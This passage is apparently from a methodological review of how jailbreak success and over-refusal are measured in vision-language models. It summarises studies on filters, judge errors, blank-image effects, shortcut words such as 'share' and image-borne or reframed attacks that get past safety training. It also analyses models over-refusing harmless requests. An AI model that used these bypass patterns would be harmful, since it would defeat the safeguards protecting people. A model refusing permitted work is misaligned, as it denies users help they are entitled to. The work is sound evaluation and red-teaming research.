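Commercial VLMs usually have several layers of defence. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four: safety training, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a filter on the user's input and a filter on the model's output. The attack in that study succeeded 58.5% of the time across 17 VLMs and 52.8% of the time on the commercial ones, so having several layers doesn't guarantee safety.

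A tester who works through a commercial interface tests all the layers together. If an attack fails, the tester can't credit the model unless the interface reports which layer stopped it. Zhu and colleagues checked responses to harmful biology prompts against the classifier that Anthropic uses to protect some of its models. A few of the 28 jailbreaks often got past it, but most almost never did. Someone testing those jailbreaks through the protected interface would have recorded a failure nearly every time, whatever the model had written.

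It also matters which filter acted. If the input filter blocks a request, the model never receives it, so the block is no evidence about the model. If the output filter blocks an answer, the model has already written something that the filter classified as harmful. Suppose that, of the 820 blocks on the filtered model in the invented example, 320 were of harmful answers and 500 were of requests. Including the blocked answers, the model gave harmful help 360 times and refused 60 times. Its refusal rate is then 14%, compared with 60% in the earlier calculation.

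Filters matter as much as training to a company deciding whether to offer the whole product, but they matter less to a claim about the model's alignment, because the same model may be available without them. Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral through Microsoft's Azure service with its guardrails turned off. They still suspected that something was filtering images, because one class of attack succeeded on GPT-4o 50% of the time as text and never as images. They had only 62 prompts of that class and couldn't see inside the system, so they couldn't be sure.

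The clearest evidence would come from running the same attempts with and without the filters. Without that test, a developer could publish how many attempts each layer stopped.

### Errors by the judge

An attack success rate also depends on the judge that decides which responses are harmful, and that judge is now usually another model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 596 text responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models raised about as many false alarms or fewer, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses.

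If 40% of the responses in a test were harmful and the judges performed as they did for Gao, the dedicated classifier would give an attack success rate of about 47%, and the least sensitive language model about 3%.

Gao also found that adding harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the answer itself, reversed the language models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start reversed 39% to 88% of verdicts. This is a particular problem when VLMs begin with a warning and then help anyway, since a judge may base its score on the warning instead of the help that follows.

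Judges can also inflate the attack success rate by flagging harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined responses from four open text models, all of which one judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 of these responses and found 5,205, or 78%, harmless. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance, and they weren't reliably right even when they agreed almost unanimously. Using only flagged responses makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary responses, because a response that one judge misclassifies is likely to be hard for others. It also means that the study can't show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

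Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of error. Let *α* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then, on average:

reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In one example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each system correctly. But it reports a success rate of 46% for the first system, where it misses more successful attacks, and 60% for the second, where it counts more failed attacks as successes.

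Solving the formula for the true rate gives:

*α* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

If a judge detects 20% of harmful responses and flags no harmless ones, a reported attack success rate of 4% means a true rate of 20%. If it detects 90% and wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses, the same 4% means a true rate of about 1.1%. Readers therefore need the judge's detection and false-alarm rates as well as the reported success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each target model and each kind of attack, since it can differ.

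False alarms also build up when a tester makes many attempts at each request and counts the request as answered if any attempt succeeds. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the model gives 50 independent harmless responses to each request, the judge will flag at least one response for about 39% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack based on heavy sampling had the highest success rate of those compared before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards.

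Real successes build up in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if a request has a 1% chance of success each time, an attacker who tries it 392 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They took the number 392 from a published study that compared its result after that many tries with another attack's result after one.

The attack image may also mislead a judge that sees it along with the response. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that rate images for quality or safety. Barely visible changes to unsafe images raised one open judge's average safety score for them from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100. These judges rated images, not responses to harmful requests, so the result shows only that an image can mislead a judge that sees it. Images made for an open model also had little effect on GPT-5, raising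 its quality scores by less than one point, although Wang and colleagues call the effect robust. A tester can avoid the problem by giving the judge the response and the original request in words, without the image.

### What the successes are worth

Even an accurate judge may count successes that do little or no harm, because some test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one asking how adult websites' subscriptions work. They thought only one of the set's ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Ren and colleagues found that their attack success rates fell when they left out requests for legal, medical and financial advice, which commercial models often answer with a warning.

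A model may also comply with a harmful request but give an answer that doesn't work. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such answers as harmful. If jailbreaks usually made models much worse at the task, an attack success rate would overstate the danger. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Zhu and colleagues measured the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. Opus 4.6 lost 2% under the strongest automated attack. They expect later models to lose even less, and they advise developers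 not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

Anthropic tested only its own models, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for helping someone carry out a harmful plan. The models lost more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. This loss may therefore still offer some protection on long, difficult tasks. On questions that mainly require knowledge, the strongest models lost almost nothing, so a tester has little reason to discount their harmful answers.

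## Whether the model is still helpful

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. A model that refused every request would pass every attack test but be useless. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests but left out the training examples of answering harmless requests on similar subjects. That version refused at least 98.8% of the harmful requests in each of six tests, but it also refused 91.3% of the requests in MOSSBench, a benchmark of 300 harmless image-and-text requests that look risky.

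A claim that a model balances safety and helpfulness therefore needs results on harmless requests too, and those results depend on which requests are tested. When the researchers put the missing examples back, the model refused only 2.0% of harmless questions similar to its training data, but 24.7% of those in MOSSBench. Testing only the first set would have made over-refusal look like hardly a problem.

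### Discrimination and threshold

A model can make two errors, refusing a harmless request (over-refusal) or complying with a harmful one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to study yes-or-no decisions, treats the model as if it gave each request a suspicion score and refused those above some threshold. Harmful requests get higher scores on average, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors.

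A model can refuse more harmful requests for two reasons. It may discriminate better between harmful and harmless requests, so that their harmfulness scores are further apart. It can then refuse more of the harmful requests and fewer of the harmless ones. Or only its threshold for refusing may have dropped, in which case it also refuses more harmless requests.

The usual measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d-prime"):

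d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1, *z*(97.7%) is about 2 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
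| Starting point | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Same discrimination, lower threshold | 97.7% | 50% | 2 |
| Better discrimination | 97.7% | 16% | 3 |

The second and third models both refuse 97.7% of harmful requests, so an attack test can't distinguish them. The second model reaches that rate by also refusing half of the harmless requests.

A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it refuses 5% of them or 95%. The formula doesn't work if either refusal rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to count half a request as having gone the other way, so that 100 refusals out of 100 become 99.5.

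### What a change of instruction does

*VLSU*, an Apple study by Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), provides data for a real example. Human annotators labelled each of its 8,187 image-text pairs safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline pairs touch on a harmful subject without any harmful aim, and a model should help with them. For example, a user might show a page from a chemistry textbook and ask what the mixtures on it could make. If the user instead asked how to make a poison, the pair would be unsafe.

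The researchers measured refusals in two models, each under one instruction that stressed harmlessness and another that stressed helpfulness. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, compares unsafe pairs with borderline ones.

| Model and instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "harmless" | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% | 1.0 |
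| Gemini 1.5 Flash, "helpful" | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, "harmless" | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, "helpful" | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% | 0.7 |

With the second instruction, Gemini refused far fewer borderline requests but also far fewer unsafe ones, so either column alone would be misleading. Most of the change was in the threshold, which moved by about 1.4 standard deviations, while d′ rose by only about 0.3.

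Gemini seems to have become slightly better at telling unsafe pairs from borderline ones. If d′ had stayed at 1.0, cutting refusals of borderline pairs to 10.4% would have cut refusals of unsafe pairs to about 40%, but Gemini still refused 53.9%. But the 40% estimate is right only if suspicion scores are equally spread out in both groups. If the scores for unsafe pairs were about 1.3 times as spread out as those for borderline pairs, a change in threshold alone would explain all of the apparent improvement. Between unsafe and safe pairs, d′ barely changed, from 1.7 under the first instruction to 1.8 under the second.

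The instruction to be helpful affected Qwen differently. The model refused more safe and borderline pairs and fewer unsafe ones, so it made more errors of both kinds. Shifting a threshold cannot increase both kinds of error, and the fall in d′ from 1.3 to 0.7 reflects this increase.

Both models are now old. Palaskar and colleagues also tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only asked them to label the pairs. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best at separating unsafe pairs from the rest, scoring 74.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. Individual human annotators scored 91. In a harder version with all three labels, five of the models correctly labelled only about 20% to 55% of pairs in which the image and text were safe separately but unsafe together. These results suggest that models still have trouble telling unsafe pairs from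 the rest. But a model's label for a request may not match whether it answers or refuses, so we need other studies to assess refusals by newer models.

### A blank image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent the same typed requests to VLMs, first alone and then with a blank white image attached, changing nothing else. The image file was identical every time, so it contained no information about any particular request.

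The test used 100 neutral requests, 100 borderline ones that sound harmful but aren't, and 100 harmful ones built to match the borderline set. The table shows the results for four commercial models, first without the image and then with it. The d′ values are calculated from the borderline and harmful results, with each response counted as a refusal unless the judge marked it as harmful.

| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Harmful requests answered | d′ |
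|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% | 2.7 → 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% | 2.1 → 2.3 |

The blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points in the first three models but had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each rate is based on only 100 requests, so a d′ value could easily be off by half a point, and none of the changes in the last column means much. The results suggest a lower threshold for refusal, with no sign that the models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

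The borderline requests in this test covered only deception and harassment, because the researchers had taken them from the start of a file sorted by topic. They then repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from ten topics, and the increases were slightly larger, at 35 to 52 points.

Claude and GPT-4o mini refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image, so a tester who used only those requests would have missed the effect in both models.

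Among seven open models, only Qwen3-VL-8B clearly refused more borderline requests with the image attached. Its refusals rose by 28 to 32 points across three runs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral-12B barely changed, and the changes in the other four (Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5) were too small to be conclusive. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B without a filter, so the effect can occur without one, but they could not rule out that filters contributed to it in the commercial models.

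Claude answered 18% of the harmful requests when they came as text alone and none when they came with a blank image. So if an attack fails after the requests are moved into images, that doesn't by itself show that the model recognises harm in images, because the presence of any image could have led it to refuse. The same effect may explain part of the gap between typed text and readable images in the Cisco experiment, although that experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

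A tester can check for this by repeating the typed requests with a blank image attached, which shows how much of the fall comes from the attachment. The tester can also put borderline requests through the same attack format as the harmful ones. If the model refuses both kinds of request about equally often, the attack is failing because the model is generally cautious.

### Safety prompts and safety training

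Developers often respond to a weakness by adding a safety instruction or training the model on more refusals. Shayegani and colleagues tried both on a weakness they found in visual grounding, where a model answers by marking a point or drawing a box on the image instead of writing a sentence. A robot or a program that controls a computer might act directly on such an answer.

They wrote 15,401 harmful requests in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other asking the model to mark the answer on the image. All five VLMs refused the second form less often in all three areas tested (direct harm, social bias and physical safety around robots). On direct harm, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% of the requests for words and 74.1% of the requests for a mark, while Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% and 9.7%.

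Changing the form of the answer was enough to produce these results, so nobody had to design an attack. Testing only written answers would have missed most of the problem.

The researchers then prompted the models not to help with dangerous or unethical requests. A second version of the prompt also let the models refuse by returning dummy coordinates. Separately, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. The table shows how these changes affected written answers on MOSSBench, which pairs its harmless requests with harmful ones. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates.

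| Version | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 15.3% | 73.8% | 1.7 |
| With the safety prompt | 27.7% | 85.2% | 1.6 |
| With the prompt allowing dummy coordinates | 40.3% | 89.8% | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 24.7% | 85.2% | 1.7 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, original | 2.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| With the safety prompt | 5.3% | 61.9% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 13.0% | 80.3% | 2.0 |

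Every change raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and d′ hardly moved. Fine-tuning VisionReasoner raised its refusals of harmful requests from 48.0% to 80.3%, but it also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 2.3% to 13.0%, so the first increase alone overstates the gain in safety.

Other training methods have reduced helpfulness far more. Shayegani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety fine-tuning raised a related Qwen model's refusal rate on MOSSBench's harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%.

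However, fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On requests to mark something on the image, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 9.7% to 96.5% for directly harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 3.7% for similar harmless ones. This raised d′, which measures that ability, from about 1.0 to 3.6. The training mixture contained both harmful and harmless requests of this kind, so the model had examples of the difference. On MOSSBench, whose requests were unlike those in training, the model refused more often but got no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

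Robot safety was also absent from the training data. In this area, the model went from refusing 4.9% of harmful requests to mark something to refusing 68.9%. The researchers had no matching harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the model learned to recognise new dangers or just became more reluctant to mark anything in scenes with robots.

### Helping without repeating the harm

These error rates treat every response as either a refusal or an answer, but developers now also train models to give safe partial answers. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tests whether VLMs do this when a harmless request comes with a harmful image. Each image showed a written instruction, either harmful or innocently reworded, and the researchers asked the model only to describe the image. They wanted it to describe the harmless parts, such as the background and layout, and warn about the text without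 repeating its dangerous content. They call this safe completion.

All but one of the 18 models described at least 98% of the innocent images. The harmful ones divided them:

| Model | Described directly | Refused | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
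| GPT-5 Nano | 85.5% | 14.5% | 12.9% |

GPT-5 Nano had the highest safe-completion rate of the 18 models, at only 12.9%. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI trained to give safe partial answers, averaged 7.9%, while the two GPT-4.1 models were close to zero. That training may have helped, but the main difference in this test was that GPT-5 models gave plain descriptions where GPT-4.1 models refused.

The refusal and safe completion labels overlap. The study's human baseline, for example, scored 100% on both. Most of GPT-5 Nano's "refusals" may therefore be the cautious but useful responses the researchers wanted, and a tester who counted only refusals would have called them over-refusal.

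A direct description isn't necessarily unsafe either, because a model that reads out a dangerous question from a picture hasn't answered it. Ren, Nakov and Naseem count this as a failure because it spreads the harmful text. That is a stricter standard than most attack tests use, so GPT-5's 97.2% doesn't mean it gave harmful help 97.2% of the time.

Some refusals occurred because a model mistakenly tried to follow the instruction written in the image when the user had asked only for a description. Llama 4 Scout described only 87.3% of the innocent images, and this mistake caused most of its failures. The test used a single request and pictures of text, so its results may not apply to photographs.

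### When caution is reasonable

A developer could argue that safety justifies over-refusal, and Ren, Nakov and Naseem acknowledge the case for this. A company has a reason to be strict because repeating text about child abuse can do harm even when the user only wants a description. But a user may want to know what a picture says to help someone who has written about harming themselves, and a flat refusal could make things worse.

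The developer might also argue that people attach images more often when they ask about something risky. If so, a model that becomes more cautious when it receives an image is responding to real evidence of risk. Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule this out, because they have no data on what users send.

They do calculate how costly a harmful answer would have to be for the extra caution to pay off. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. Let *k* be the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. Attaching the blank image then breaks even when

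*k* = ((1 − π) / π) × (rise in refusals of harmless requests / fall in harmful answers)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the second fraction is 51/18, or about 2.8. If 1% of requests are harmful, *k* is about 280, so the extra caution is worth it only if one harmful answer is worse than 280 needless refusals. If 10% are harmful, *k* falls to about 26. For GPT-4o mini, which had fewer harmful answers to prevent, *k* is 670 at 1% and 61 at 10%.

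The right value of π is probably higher than the share of harmful requests in all traffic. Claude and GPT-4o mini did not refuse neutral requests more often with the image attached, so the relevant share for them is that of harmful requests among sensitive ones. Someone worried about the model helping with a biological weapon could accept any of these values of *k*, but even 26 seems too high if the worry is help with a rude message.

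The trade-off looks worst for a model that already refuses nearly everything harmful. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 2% of the plain harmful requests without an image and 1% with a blank one, but the blank image raised its refusals of borderline requests by 29 points. The researchers then tried a harder set of harmful requests written in four ways, which succeeded between 17% and 63% of the time. The blank image lowered the success rate for three of the four, and two of those drops, of 10 and 12 points, were statistically significant. It raised the fourth by 10 points, though that could be chance. So the added caution can still help somewhat against attacks, even if it makes almost no difference for ordinary harmful requests.

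Zhang and colleagues found that refusals depended on which meaningless image the models received, which shouldn't happen if the models were sensibly treating an attached image as a sign of risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate on borderline requests was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. Telling the models to ignore the image reduced refusals by only 6 to 12 points in the three commercial models that showed the effect.

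The blank image hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a system message telling it to disregard any attached file raised its refusals from 14% to 40% when no file was attached. A bare instruction to respond to the text accounted for about 10 points of that rise.

Two of the open models became less safe with the blank image attached. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 48% to 81% against Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% against LLaVA-1.5. Neither model showed a clear change in its refusals of borderline requests. Because attaching an image can also make a model less careful, a developer who wants a model to be more careful with images has to train it for that and then measure both error rates.

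## Whether refusals follow meaning or form

Several VLMs refused requests at a different rate when a blank white image was attached, even though the image didn't change what the user wanted. If safety training had taught those models what makes a request harmful, they should still refuse a harmful request when its wording, language or medium changes but its meaning doesn't. A model that had only learned what harmful requests usually look like would refuse familiar versions and answer unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of model would do well on a test made up of familiar attacks.

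The usual explanation for the second kind of learning is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities generalise further than its safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term. One of its examples is text in an unusual encoding, which large models learn to read in pretraining but probably never learn to refuse. The paper names a second cause, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse.

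Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming, which safety training should have covered, and on over 96% of all the requests tried. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the explanation and adds that safety training tends to overfit the patterns in its limited data. Wei and colleagues also warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse, because each new ability needs its own safety training. This warning applies to vision-language models because reading images is a major new ability.

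### The matched comparison

A tester can find out which kind of learning took place by writing each harmful request in several forms with the same meaning and comparing the refusal rates across forms. Here are invented results for two models and 200 requests. The counts leave out requests that the model misunderstood.

| Form | In the safety training? | Refusals, model A | Refusals, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
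| Plain typed request | Yes | 196 of 200 (98%) | 196 of 200 (98%) |
| Request written in an image | Yes | 184 of 190 (97%) | 184 of 190 (97%) |
| New wording | No | 192 of 200 (96%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |
| New kind of image | No | 114 of 120 (95%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |

The results in the first two rows don't distinguish the models. Only the results on forms held back from training show that model B learned what the training requests looked like rather than what they meant.

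Checking that the model understood each request matters as much as testing new forms. Without that check, model A's refusal rate in the last row would be 114 of 200, or 57%, and the tester would report a large gap that came mostly from the model misreading requests. Each form also needs some harmless requests, in case the form makes the model more likely to refuse any request.

Overall refusal rates can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in each of two forms. It may have refused the same 80 both times, or it may have refused 60 in both forms, 20 only in the first and another 20 only in the second. In the second case, the form decided the outcome for 40 requests, even though the rates are equal. Testers should therefore count how many requests changed outcome as well as compare the rates.

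*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a model on 100 harmful requests paired with disguised versions, then testing it on 100 other requests disguised in the same format. A good result on this test shows that the training generalizes to new requests, but it gives little evidence about how the model would handle a new disguise.

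### One word, in either direction

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a model learning the wrong lesson. It studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 after safety fine-tuning on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs images with harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. By the usual measure, the fine-tuning worked almost perfectly. The share of VLGuard's harmful test requests that the smaller model answered fell from 64.3% to 0.2%.

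In the training data, more than 80% of the harmless questions happened to begin with "what", while "share" appeared only in harmful requests. Neither word has much to do with harm, but a model can lower its training error by relying on them.

The researchers reworded harmful requests to open with the first word and harmless requests to open with the second. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with the researchers' proposed remedy in the last two rows.

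| Version | Harmful requests answered, original wording | Reworded, one try | Reworded, any of three tries | Harmless requests refused, original wording | Reworded, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.3% | 74.4% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety data mixed into fine-tuning | 0.2% | 24.7% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Safety data added afterwards | 0.2% | 25.3% | 46.8% | 2.7% | 90.8% |
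| Unlearning, NPO | 2.5% | 7.0% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning, RMU | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The paper's headline result overstates the effect of the rewording because it compares one try with the original wording to three with the new wording. The one-try column is fairer, and its results are still bad. With both rewordings in place, the model in the second row refused 70.1% of harmful requests and 91.8% of harmless ones. Its d′, which measures how well it tells the two apart, fell from about 4.5 to about −0.9. The negative value means it was more likely to refuse a harmless request than a harmful one.

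Chen and colleagues checked that the word itself was responsible. Harmful requests paraphrased without the word had almost no effect. Masking "what" in the model's input sharply raised the probability of a refusal, while masking "share" lowered it. The 13-billion-parameter model behaved much the same way.

They also ran GCG, the automated text attack, on the model in the second row. With three tries allowed, it succeeded only 5.5% of the time. A tester who relied on GCG would have judged the model nearly safe and missed a weakness that one ordinary word exposed. But this was a transfer attack, since the researchers had developed the GCG text on the original LLaVA. A new search on the fine-tuned model might have succeeded more often.

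Their remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove what a model has learned from certain data. In the version called RMU, training on each harmful example *x* reduces

‖M(*x*) − *c***v**‖²

where M(*x*) is the model's internal representation of the example, **v** is a random vector and *c* sets its size. The representation of harmful material drifts towards noise. NPO, the other version, pushes the model's behaviour on harmful inputs away from what it was before. Neither method gives the model refusals to copy, so there is no refusal label for a stray word to become attached to. Further training on harmless data preserves the model's general abilities, and RMU cost the smaller model less than two points of accuracy on each of four question-answering tests.

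Unlearning greatly narrowed the gap between wordings but didn't close it. It also produced a strange kind of safety. In the original wording, the RMU model refused only 4.8% of harmful requests, fewer than the model with no safety fine-tuning, and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. It must somehow distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, since it still answers the harmless ones. But a user whose legitimate question it mistook for a harmful one would get an irrelevant answer, with no refusal or explanation.

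LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and a careful developer could balance the opening words of safe and unsafe training questions. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a newer training dataset, goes further. It contains 10,115 pairs in which both versions have the same typed question, but an edit to the image makes one safe and the other unsafe, so no word in the question can predict the right response.

However, balancing one part of the input can leave a shortcut in the other. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes the reverse design, which pairs a harmful and a harmless request about the same photograph. Small classifiers were trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's internal activations to distinguish the two requests. A classifier scored 0.94 when the model was given the photograph and 0.96 when it was given a plain grey square, where 0.5 is chance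 and 1 is perfect. Removing every pair that contained an obviously dangerous word made no real difference. The phrasing alone was enough to distinguish the requests, so success on such pairs can't show that a model uses the picture.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most systematic evidence on newer models comes from *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026). Most collections of attacks change the request, its framing and the image all at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change mattered. *MMJailBench* combines 272 harmful aims with six framings, five kinds of accompanying image and two ways of presenting the instruction, as typed text or as text inside the image. The researchers tested all 16,320 combinations on 16 models.

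The table shows six of the models. A range is the difference in attack success rate, in percentage points, between a factor's most and least successful settings.

| Model | Average success | Range across framings | Range across image types | Range between carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.8% | 15.6 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
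| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded almost identically to typed and image-borne instructions, but attack success rates varied by 32.1 points across framings. At least one framing therefore succeeded 32% of the time or more, several times the model's average. A tester who compared only typed and image-borne instructions would have missed this variation and might have concluded that Claude's refusals follow meaning.

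GPT-5 has the smallest framing range of the 16 models, but its rates are so low that they leave little room for a gap between framings. GPT-5 also judged all the answers in the study, including its own.

Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation. Framing did produce more variation than image type, which has nearly as many settings. For 14 of the 16 models, the range across harmful aims was larger than the range across framings, but the two aren't comparable because there were 272 aims and only six framings, and a range tends to be wider when it covers more settings.

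The researchers also found that models misunderstood the instruction in 0.4% of responses to typed text and 4.1% of responses to text in images. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, and instructions in images 40.6%. Without the misunderstandings, the rates are 50.9% and 42.3%, so misunderstanding explains only about a sixth of the difference.

Images relevant to the request raised the success rate. It was 34.8% with no image and 35.5% with an unrelated nature photograph, but 43.2% with images of danger and 47.7% with a picture of an authorisation document. The document arguably changes the meaning of the request. A security professional with permission may be entitled to help that a stranger isn't, and a model that takes the document into account is responding to evidence, however easy it is to fake. But images of danger grant nobody permission, and they raised the rate by about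 two-thirds as much as the document did.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, studied the effects of individual image properties. Using 313 requests and five models, they kept every character of the harmful instruction the same and varied the picture around it. They attributed an effect to a property only if no other property they measured had also changed.

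Images had a large effect overall. GPT-4o gave harmful help with 1.3% of the bare requests, none of those with a harmless unrelated image, and 28.4% of those with one kind of published attack image. It was much harder to identify which property of the images was responsible. Five comparisons passed the statistical tests, but only one satisfied the rule. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing pictures related to the request with similar but unrelated ones lowered the success rate by 12 points. No other model showed a clear effect, though the experiment could easily have missed one smaller than 6 to 10 points. The 12-point drop is also not much larger than the roughly 10 points by which different judges tended to disagree.

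An early experiment in the study seemed to show that dividing an image into more parts raised the attack success rate on Gemma 3 4B by 46 points. The researchers then noticed that the text of the request was missing from the images with few parts and visible in those with many. Had they not noticed, they would have mistaken the model's failure to see the request for evidence about its safety training. In a corrected test that kept the text visible and varied how many distinct pictures surrounded it, the rate changed by less than one point. That test didn't vary the number of parts, so whether the number matters is still an open question.

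Two versions of an attack image that differed in their padding and borders had success rates of 60% and 41% on the same model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap may mean that refusals depend partly on form, since white space around a picture hardly changes its meaning.

### Text, images and languages

Mismatched generalization suggests that safety training based mostly on text should work less well on images, and some evidence supports this. Xiao and colleagues paired an unsafe image with two prompts that had the same aim, one explicit and one innocently worded. In the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the two versions had similar internal representations of their content, but the explicit one lay much further in the direction associated with refusal. It seems that explicit wording, more than the underlying meaning, moved the models toward refusal.

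Li and colleagues found the same dependence in behaviour. When the typed request was openly harmful, five of the ten models they tested refused it more than 90% of the time, whatever image came with it. When the typed question was harmless but the image was harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Some of the models' answers may have been appropriate, since a harmless question about a disturbing picture can deserve a reply.

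Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 40.9% of harmful requests when they were encoded as images and 10.7% in the equivalent text form, counting the best of five tries. Several other models showed little or no gap.

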